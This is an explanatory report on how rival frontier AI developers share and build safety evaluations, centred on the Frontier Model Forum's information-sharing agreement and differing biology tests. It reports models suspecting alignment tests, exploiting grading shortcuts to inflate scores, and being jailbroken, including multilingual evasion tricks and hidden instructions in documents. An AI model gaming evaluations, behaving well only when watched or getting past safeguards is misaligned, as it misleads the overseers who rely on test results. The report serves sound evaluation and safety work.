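# How competing AI developers coordinate on safety testing methods

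## What safety testing involves and which parts can be shared

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which are structured tests in which evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and judge risk from how it responds. They report the results in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which they publish with the model. Governments and independent organisations also run tests, but much of the work still happens inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

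Several other organizations are involved. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, along with a March 2025 agreement on exchanging safety information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK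 AISI). Among outside evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for estimating how long a task a model can complete unaided, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or covertly work against their developers. Both recently signed new access agreements with OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

### Three kinds of test

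A capability evaluation measures whether a model can perform a dangerous task. In the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the model must find the fault in a laboratory protocol that has gone wrong. Developers prefer to run such tests on a version of the model that refuses less often, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to, and somebody may later find a way around its refusals.

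An alignment evaluation examines what a model tends to do, particularly whether it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one that Apollo ran on GPT-5.5. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to erase some of its knowledge or block its release, then watched for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. Good behavior is weaker evidence of a model's tendencies when the model suspects it is being tested.

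A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. UK AISI's specialists attacked the protections meant to keep GPT-5.5 from helping with malicious hacking. OpenAI says they found a single attack pattern that worked for every malicious request the company had supplied.

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published the industry's own attempt at a common vocabulary, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It says that current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology, and classifies them by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks (standardised, usually automated question sets), red-teaming (experts playing the attacker) and controlled trials with human subjects. Classified by objective, the evaluations are maximal capability evaluations, which look for the upper limit of what a model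 can do before safeguards are added; safeguard evaluations, which measure what it can still do afterwards; and uplift studies. An uplift study in biology might give one group of people the model and another group only web search, ask both to complete steps in making a pathogen, and treat the difference in success as the risk the model adds.

This scheme has no separate heading for alignment evaluation. The FMF also excluded alignment from its longer 2025 technical report on capability testing, and OpenAI says in its playbook that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. Competing developers have agreed on far more shared terms for describing models' capabilities than for describing how models tend to behave.

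### The parts of an evaluation

"Sharing a test" can mean handing over any of several things, some of which are much more valuable to a competitor than others.

Every evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the model's help, by what steps, and where they would get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives laboratory skill as an example of such an obstacle. If experts think that novices attempting to make a biological weapon fail at the hands-on work, the developer tests whether the model can get a novice through it. A rival that received the threat model would know what to test and would save much of the expense of consulting specialists. The developer that shared it would give up little of commercial value and might receive corrections in return. Threat models can be wrong, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that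 a model could fail a test of devising new biological threats and still help an attacker in ways that nobody had tested. The main objection to sharing threat models widely is that attackers could use the list of obstacles too.

A rival that receives a developer's task set, meaning the questions or exercises in a test, mostly saves money and time. DualChem, for example, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and unveiled in October 2026, has 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level reviewers checked. But sharing can make the test useless to its owner, because questions that circulate may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. Evaluators call this contamination, and Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop it was the reason for withholding the data (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The Frontier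 Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) adds that a developer acting in bad faith can game a test whose design it knows, and that questions about weapons may be hazardous in themselves. The FMF suggests publishing some of the questions and withholding the rest. A private exchange between two companies keeps the questions off the internet but gives them to another organisation that trains models.

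Elicitation covers everything evaluators do to bring out a model's full ability, including the wording of prompts, the tools, the number of tries, the computing budget, and sometimes extra training. Much of it is built into the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. When UK AISI raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that it was still rising at the largest budget. A rival that received good elicitation methods might therefore discover that its own reassuringly low scores had understated its models' abilities. Elicitation methods are probably also what a developer would least like to share, because a harness that works for a long hacking exercise is likely to work for long office tasks too, which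 makes it part of the product. A harness can also be part of an attack, as when UK AISI's team built a custom one to apply its jailbreak repeatedly.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as success, and its decisions can change a result substantially. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, as OpenAI describes it, counting all the model's successes gave it a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that the model had obtained by exploiting shortcuts. The rule for counting attempts also affects scores. According to the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow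 the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A rival that received the grader could check whether its own scoring counts the same shortcuts as successes. The owner loses little by sharing the grader unless somebody trains a model against it, in which case that model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

The threshold for concern is the level of performance at which the developer adds safeguards, runs harder tests or holds the model back. Developers already publish thresholds in general words, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum counts turning those words into a score among the most challenging parts of the exercise. One common approach uses human expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert, the developer treats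 the obstacle as still in place. Sharing the exact number would show a rival how cautious the developer is and perhaps what could delay its next launch. It would also make it harder for the developer to change the threshold later without anyone noticing.

The last part is the result, which developers disclose more readily than any other part. It shows competitors how far ahead the developer is and what problems to expect from their own next model, and it can also bring the developer bad press. OpenAI reported that on one of its internal benchmarks, which tests models as they operate a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed at the same time that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) reported both findings.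 The two percentages do not enable a competitor to run the same test on its own model.

### What a published result leaves out

That gap between result and method is common in system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist of what a reader needs in order to judge a chemical or biological benchmark. Its headings follow the components above fairly closely: threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, human baseline, and interpretation. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could pass if its developer described it fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among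 the most detailed of their time, but none contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

All three companies had used some version of SecureBio's virology test, and the choice of version affected how o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. OpenAI ran the test as ordinary multiple choice with one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

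The rest of the biology testing overlapped even less. OpenAI used long-form questions on biological risk, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on weapons knowledge, and Google DeepMind used a public proxy test for dangerous knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also lists, under Anthropic's higher safety level, a creative-biology test from SecureBio and short computational tasks from the firm Faculty. When two companies each announce that biology testing raised no concern, they may have used different questions, budgets, and thresholds.

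How much the inconsistency matters depends on the kind of test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that developers set up even a simple science quiz, GPQA-Diamond, in different ways, but their reported scores matched those of independent runs. Inconsistency is more worrying for longer tasks that require tools. SWE-bench Verified, formerly the standard test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. OpenAI reported scores on 477 of them while Anthropic moved to the full set, and the two companies averaged different numbers of trials. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of that benchmark, concludes that the two companies' figures were never comparable. Programming scores are not safety results, but tests for dangerous capabilities in hacking and AI research also use long tasks that require tools.

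Fuller publication would fix only some of this. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen them. Developers' reporting still falls short of such proposals. In autumn 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that system cards could give little detail on how developers had reached their results.

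### Who pays for a better test

A better test is useful to every developer, since their models are similar enough to fail in similar ways, but one company pays to build it and bears the embarrassment of what it finds. Suppose a test costs *c* to build and run, the owner loses a further *e* through bad publicity or delay caused by its findings, and the test is worth *b* to each of *n* developers. The industry gains if *nb* is greater than *c + e*, but a company acting alone gains only if *b* is greater than *c + e*. With six developers, no company has a reason to build a test whose full cost is between *b* and 6*b*, even though all of them would like to have it.

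A company can avoid embarrassing results by not testing for them. For example, a developer that never checks whether its model's reasoning has become harder to monitor has nothing awkward to put in its system card. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* makes the related point that new benchmarks are complex and expensive to build, and that for now every company benefits from the ambiguity of reporting its own scores.

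But testing also benefits the developer that does it. A developer that finds a weakness during training can fix it before customers or attackers run into it, and the same author thinks that the first company to accept independent measurement could present itself as transparent and draw attention to its competitors' refusals. Companies also give some knowledge away. In November 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how models behave over a longer conversation. As Kumari describes it, this criticism applies to common industry practice, and any rival can act on it for free. Developers will therefore probably do some testing and sharing, but too little of both.

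How far competitors should go beyond that depends on four questions. What do they find when they test each other's models, and would the owner have found it anyway? Does pooling methods make tests better, or only more alike? What does the law allow rivals to tell each other? When a test reveals a failure, should the public learn whose model it was?

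## The case for voluntary exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

A developer that finds a dangerous weakness in its model has reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the finding invites bad press and may help attackers, and telling a regulator may bring penalties. Supporters of voluntary exchange argue that the developer will speak more freely in private to competitors, who have the expertise to understand the problem and may well have it in their own models. The Frontier Model Forum runs such an exchange for its six members.

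The arrangement changes the calculation at the end of the previous section, in which a company acting alone builds a test only if the benefit *b* is greater than the building cost *c* plus the embarrassment *e*. Confidentiality reduces the embarrassment to a smaller amount, *e′*, and joint funding, split equally among *n* members, reduces each member's cost to *c/n*. Even the member whose model does worst then gains as long as *b* is greater than *c/n + e′*. Suppose a test costs three times what it is worth to any one company. None would build it alone, but six companies splitting the cost equally would each pay half of what the test is worth to them.

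Each member would still prefer the others to pay, so the FMF makes contributing a condition of entry. According to its *Membership* page, a company must commit to taking part in workshops and to funding the safety work for at least three years. These commitments secure money and attendance but not candor, since a member can read everything its competitors send and contribute little of its own.

### From the founding to the agreement

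The four founders announced the FMF on 26 July 2023. In their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they said they would focus at first on "a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks". They also promised secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks, following responsible disclosure in cybersecurity. Under that practice, a researcher tells a program's maker about a flaw privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

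The FMF has a policy against lobbying, as its executive director, Chris Meserole, noted in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his written testimony to a House subcommittee. It has the US tax status of a business association. Fortune's report on the launch, Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (2023), suggested in its headline that the FMF might be "the first true A.I. lobby" and described a trade organization that wanted to help craft new regulations.

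According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon and Meta had to show before joining in May 2024 that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safety measures into them. Its written criteria are more specific, requiring applicants to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks and to provide evidence that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.

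The FMF then spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what competitors could tell one another and what legal protection they would need. In the meantime, it tested information sharing on material that members were publishing anyway. It helped notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and about OpenAI's published reports on threats it had detected. In March 2025, twenty months after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all six members had signed the agreement.

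### What members may tell each other

The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and members may exchange details of the attackers' identities and methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating autonomously.

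A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, detecting threats and designing evaluations. A company may also generate artificial training data from it to close a known safety gap in its own model.

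Suppose Anthropic found a jailbreak that got its model to plan a cyberattack. Anthropic could send the jailbreak through the FMF to the relevant teams at the other five companies. Google could try it on Gemini, train Gemini to resist it, and add it to the tests it runs on later versions. Google could not use the information to make Gemini a better commercial product. But nothing in the FMF's published descriptions suggests that Anthropic would have to send the jailbreak, or that Google would have to tell anyone whether it worked.

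The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has described only in broad terms what members exchanged in the first year. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Three months later, the FMF said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures or specific examples.

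The agreement lists "model evaluations" as a permitted use of shared information, but not as a category of information to share. A developer may therefore turn a competitor's jailbreak into a test, but the agreement has no separate category for the competitor's task sets, elicitation methods or graders. In practice, shared information and testing methods overlap. A collection of jailbreaks provides most of what a company needs for a safeguard test, because the company can run each one on its model and count how many succeed. The FMF has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that might come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

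Capability evaluations probably benefit less, because a member might learn that a competitor's model can now do something dangerous without learning how the competitor brought out the ability or scored it. Alignment evaluations are the most doubtful case. A model's tendency to deceive its developer could plausibly count as a weakness that compromises safety, but the FMF's examples concern attackers and dangerous abilities.

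### Why supporters want the exchange to stay private

The FMF's central argument is that information sharing soon loses its value if companies fear that what they disclose will bring regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. A developer that expects any of these will have its lawyers review every message, so its competitors will hear about problems late or in vague terms.

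Publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would also be dangerous, helping attackers most in the weeks before every developer had fixed its models. The Frontier Model Forum intends to share some tools and resources privately because they are too sensitive to release, and experts review its publications on AI and hacking before they appear, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

The FMF defends the agreement's narrow scope on similar practical grounds. It argues that a broad duty to share would overwhelm security teams with messages without context, while three defined categories ensure that the people who receive a warning can act on it. Meserole also argued to Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share.

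These arguments explain well why a company might tell its competitors about a jailbreak that it would never publish. They are less convincing about findings that would slow the company's own next release. A jailbreak that works on several models affects all of their developers, and the company that reports it first looks competent. But if a company reports that its own unreleased model has crossed a threshold for concern, competitors learn about both the model's abilities and its likely launch date. Confidentiality keeps that information from the press, but not from the competitors the company would want to keep it from.

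### Why the FMF separates sharing from reporting

Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents. In May 2026 the FMF distinguished its own work, information sharing, from incident reporting and incident response. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected company's engineers, lawyers and security staff normally lead.

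A single jailbreak could lead to voluntary sharing, mandatory reporting and an internal response. A developer that discovers it in testing might warn its competitors. If criminals later use it in an attack serious enough to meet the legal definition of a reportable incident, the developer must notify the authority. Meanwhile, its engineers close the criminals' accounts and repair the safeguard.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants to keep voluntary sharing between developers separate from mandatory incident reporting, mainly because mandatory reporting can discourage sharing. If warning a competitor about a near-miss could create a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will "rationally limit what they share". Near-misses and odd results are often too minor for a formal report but still useful to other developers, so the FMF would send them through voluntary channels. It also warns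 that broad definitions of an incident would make serious cases harder to find among minor ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports if authorities expected companies to have found the cause already. The FMF told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

An industry body has an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the argument about near-misses has support from outside the industry. American pilots report near-misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database. The FMF cites aviation as a field to learn from. Its exchange offers companies similar confidentiality, but it has no public database, and the companies' own association runs it. An authority that relies on formal reports could therefore miss a pattern of small failures across several developers,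 even if they all knew about it.

### What the published guidance contains

Most of what the FMF offers on testing methods is public. Its staff interview safety experts at the member companies, hold workshops with them, and write up the practices they have in common, according to the first brief of the series.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April 2025, is the longest of these documents on testing for dangerous abilities. It describes three methods, which require very different amounts of resources. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the developer has already judged safe, the developer can usually stop testing there. The work is mostly automatic and takes days, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier judgment.

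If the new model scores higher, the developer may move to a bottleneck assessment, which tests whether the model removes one of the obstacles in the threat model. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic method is a threat simulation assessment, which in biology can be an uplift study that covers harmless versions of an attack's main steps. These studies are so expensive that the FMF doubts whether developers can run one for every model. It suggests using them occasionally to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models. It would make sense for several developers to fund these studies together, since the results would be relevant to all of their models.

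The FMF also points out a risk that no developer can find by testing only its own model. One company's model may be good at devising an attack but poor at the practical details, while a competitor's model has the opposite strengths. Each could pass its own developer's bottleneck assessment, and an attacker could use both. To test for this, a tester would need access to both models, or the developers would need to compare their results in detail. This risk is one of the best arguments for cooperation in the FMF's guidance, although the FMF mentions it only as a limitation of the method.

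Much of the remaining advice is about organizing the work. Developers should keep the people who test a model separate from those who build it, and may want to separate both from whoever decides on its release. They may also write down their questions and scoring rules before a test begins, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the result. The FMF adds that fixing these in advance is sometimes undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. Much of the document is similarly permissive. It describes what "some developers" do without naming them and sets no computing budget or passing score, so a company new to the field could use it to plan a testing program but not to reproduce any member's results.

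The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) addresses the practice of testing for the most dangerous abilities mainly in English, a weakness that developers probably share. Attackers can translate a forbidden request into a language in which the model had little safety training, mix several languages in one prompt, or write the request in a different script. They can also hide foreign-language instructions in a document that an AI agent will read.

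The best evidence in the brief comes from governments. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and used them to test models' safeguards. Protections against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. In several languages, grades assigned by models also differed substantially from those of human experts, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. A developer that relied on an automatic grader could therefore misjudge its safeguards in those languages without noticing.

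The FMF recommends checking each grader separately in every language. It also recommends testing the model apart from the finished product, because a fault may lie in the model's training or in the filters around it. Evaluators should measure how much the model helps an attacker beyond what the attacker could find by searching the web in the same language. Since nobody can test thousands of languages thoroughly, the FMF proposes full testing for a set of high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard for those with little available text. Jailbreak tests should cover a wider range of languages, because attackers can choose any language.

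Pooling would make sense for multilingual tests because a good one needs native speakers who are also experts in a field such as virology or hacking. There are few such people, and six companies looking for them separately would duplicate a lot of work. The FMF therefore calls for shared testing infrastructure with controlled access, though in July 2026 this was still a proposal. Sharing tests would also be difficult because dangerous questions could leak from every translator and translation service that handles them, export rules may limit who can see the questions, and a translated test may already be compromised if the English original has leaked into training data. The FMF described how multilingual tests can fail but reported no results from its members' own tests.

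Later in 2026 the FMF drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is closer to a common measure. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, it rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much hacking ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The gain in ability matters most, and a jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools gets a zero for it. Such a scale would help members decide which jailbreaks in a shared collection to fix first. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

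The FMF has also helped to pay for tests. Its partner, the AI Safety Fund, made its first research grants in April 2024. Together they had allocated more than $10 million by December 2025, Meserole reported in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*. He gave SecureBio's virology test as an example of the work they supported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used that test, which makes it the clearest known case of joint funding producing a test that competitors run. But they used different versions, so joint funding did not lead the companies to run the test in the same way.

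### What outsiders can check, and who is outside

Nobody outside the member companies can see the exchange, so the public has only the FMF's word that it works. Secrecy about individual jailbreaks is easy to justify, but the FMF could still publish how many jailbreaks members exchanged in a year, how many of them worked on a second company's model, and how long the repairs took. It could do this without naming a company or helping an attacker. The number that worked on a second company's model would be particularly useful, because the case for exchange depends on competitors' models having similar weaknesses.

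Progress with governments has also been slow. The founders promised in 2023 to build channels for sharing information among companies and governments, but in May 2026 the FMF was still exploring how to share it with government partners. Individual developers have voluntary channels to CAISI. Even so, Meserole told Congress in June that policymakers had known relatively little about how quickly models' hacking abilities were growing. He took this as a reason to strengthen the existing channels, though a critic could see it as evidence that they had failed to keep policymakers informed.

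Neither xAI nor any Chinese company was among the FMF's six members in June 2026. If members fix a weakness and an outside developer never hears about it, an attacker can switch to that developer's model. In February 2026 the FMF announced plans for a trial exchange with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, and in May it said it was still working on the expansion.

The membership criteria contain no rule about nationality, but Chinese developers would face particular difficulties. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could speed up their development through adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission and so copies its abilities but not its safeguards. American companies that share this concern are unlikely to send those rivals working jailbreaks, even if export law allowed it. Some members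 also seem to want more than voluntary exchange, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a separate standards body, SAFA.

### Tools that anyone can use

Developers outside the FMF can still use tests and software that others release openly. UK AISI released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. An Inspect test consists of a dataset of questions, a "solver" that contains the prompts and tools for eliciting the model's ability, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. Two organizations that use Inspect can therefore exchange a complete test that either can run. METR and Apollo Research have adopted it.

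Anthropic released Petri, a tool for alignment evaluation, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent discovering fraud at the company where it works. One model plays the user and simulates the agent's tools while the model under test responds, and another model grades the conversation for deception and other unwanted behavior. Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 such scenarios on 14 models, including competitors'. UK AISI used an early version when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Petri runs on Inspect.

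Open release thus covers alignment testing, where the FMF has published least, and xAI and DeepSeek can use the material as easily as Google can. A competitor that distrusts Anthropic's scenarios or grading instructions can also read and change them. However, open release suits harmless material best, since nobody would publish a collection of detailed questions about pathogens this way. Public scenarios can also contaminate training data, and a model that recognizes one may behave well only for the test.

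## The case for each developer building its own tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum but still design many of their most important safety evaluations themselves. Secrecy and habit probably explain some of this, but there are also good reasons for it, some of which concern the quality of the tests rather than the companies' commercial interests.

### Different methods find different failures

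Every test depends on its designers' guesses about what could go wrong. If six companies adopt the same test, they also adopt its wrong guesses, and all six may release models with the same undetected failure. Teams that work separately will probably make different mistakes. Meserole testified to Congress that no single benchmark or method could fully capture models' hacking abilities. He wanted a mix that included automated benchmarks, expert-led exercises, and uplift studies.

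A second method proved useful before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, on 17 November 2026. The model has two layers of protection against biological misuse. It is trained to refuse, and separate classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) block what it might let through. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions that OpenAI supplied with different layers switched off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, a weakness that earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had not shown. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness.

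This is good evidence for using more than one method, but it does little to support developers working alone, because the test came from outside OpenAI. If OpenAI runs only its own tests on GPT, and Anthropic runs only its own on Claude, each model is tested with only one of the two methods. The variety helps only if somebody runs both methods on the same model. It also helps less if separate teams make the same mistakes, which is likely when they consult the same specialists and read the same guidance.

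### How three developers test for biological risk

Biology shows how far the methods have diverged. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate group of tests for each of the company's two levels of concern, High and Critical. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, Sol, meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scores were slightly lower than earlier results on the High-level tests and slightly higher on the Critical-level tests.

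Many of OpenAI's tests are questions and prediction tasks that the model answers by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biorisk knowledge, along with predictions about proteins and viruses. It also lists a "multi-select" virology test, which suggests OpenAI has moved towards the format SecureBio recommends.

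*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three newer tests that come closer to original research, which OpenAI calls exploratory. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. EUREKA-Bench has the model invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and measures their accuracy and novelty separately. The third test, from the firm Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete unaided.

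Anthropic's main published evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from participants who had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with the model, on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders scored their reports, and according to the system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario. These are estimates by graders and participants, not measured comparisons with teams that lacked the model.

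Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A blogger agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed the decision.

Google organises its testing around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An earlier version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes setting these levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sets out an approach to elicitation for all risk areas. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers threat modelling, assessments against a Critical Capability Level and a second, "tracked" level, further question sets,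 and independent outside testing. The report also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | CB-2, for novel weapons | Critical and tracked capability levels |
| Tasks | Laboratory questions, predictions, simulated laboratory work | Research projects lasting up to 16 hours | Assessments against each level, plus further question sets |
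| Elicitation | Versions with safeguards removed, in SecureBio's tests | People working with the model and its tools | One approach set out for all risk areas |
| Conclusion | High reached | CB-2 not reached | Several thresholds not ruled out, across all risk areas |

A reader can compare the companies' general approaches. All three test their models' biology capabilities against a threshold for severe harm and let outsiders test the models before or around release. Scores are also comparable when one organisation runs the same test on several models in the same format, as SecureBio did with its virology test on OpenAI's o1 and o3. If the tasks and graders were similar, Anthropic's figures of 8.4 and 15 days suggest that its newer model saves specialists more time.

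Results from different companies are much harder to compare. A probability forecast in Bio-Probe can't be converted into a feasibility rating of 3 out of 10. "High reached" at OpenAI and "CB-2 not reached" at Anthropic don't mean that OpenAI's model is more dangerous, since the two thresholds describe different abilities. Thresholds also change. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found many of Google's scores impossible to interpret, and thought Google had chosen which older model to compare with Argon so that Argon always came out ahead.

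The same problem affects tests of whether AI can speed up AI research. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to meet its High threshold for self-improvement, while Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its own threshold for that risk. thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, though that estimate was for a different internal model that he considers close in ability. Someone who saw only the two companies' conclusions could easily think they had measured the same thing and got opposite results.

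This much variety is useful if developers are still learning what to measure, but the argument about blind spots requires far less. Two companies could use different tasks and still define a common threshold, or add one shared test to their own.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

The most familiar objection to a common test is that its questions and answers can end up in training data. A model that can browse the web may also find leaked answers during the test. After Anthropic improved its checks on Claude Opus 4.6, it found 11 unintended solutions in the model's answers to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

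That change is small, but in a test with only 21 questions, three false successes would add 14 percentage points. This is one reason for OpenAI to keep the experimental results in Bio-Probe private. Once the academics publish them, a model may be able to recall the outcome of an experiment it was supposed to predict.

A test can also lose its value without any leak. If a developer trains a model on jailbreaks from one automated attacker and then tests it on more from the same attacker, a high score may show only that the model recognises that attacker's style. OpenAI therefore generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra with an attacker it had kept out of training, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If the model resisted both attackers, its resistance had probably generalised. An outsider cannot set up this comparison without knowing which attackers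 the developer used in training.

Developers that own their tests can also replace them quickly. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models scored too high for the results to be informative. On a newer test, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so that test may soon stop being useful too. Replacing a shared test would require several companies to agree, and in the meantime they might keep reporting high scores on a test that no longer measured much.

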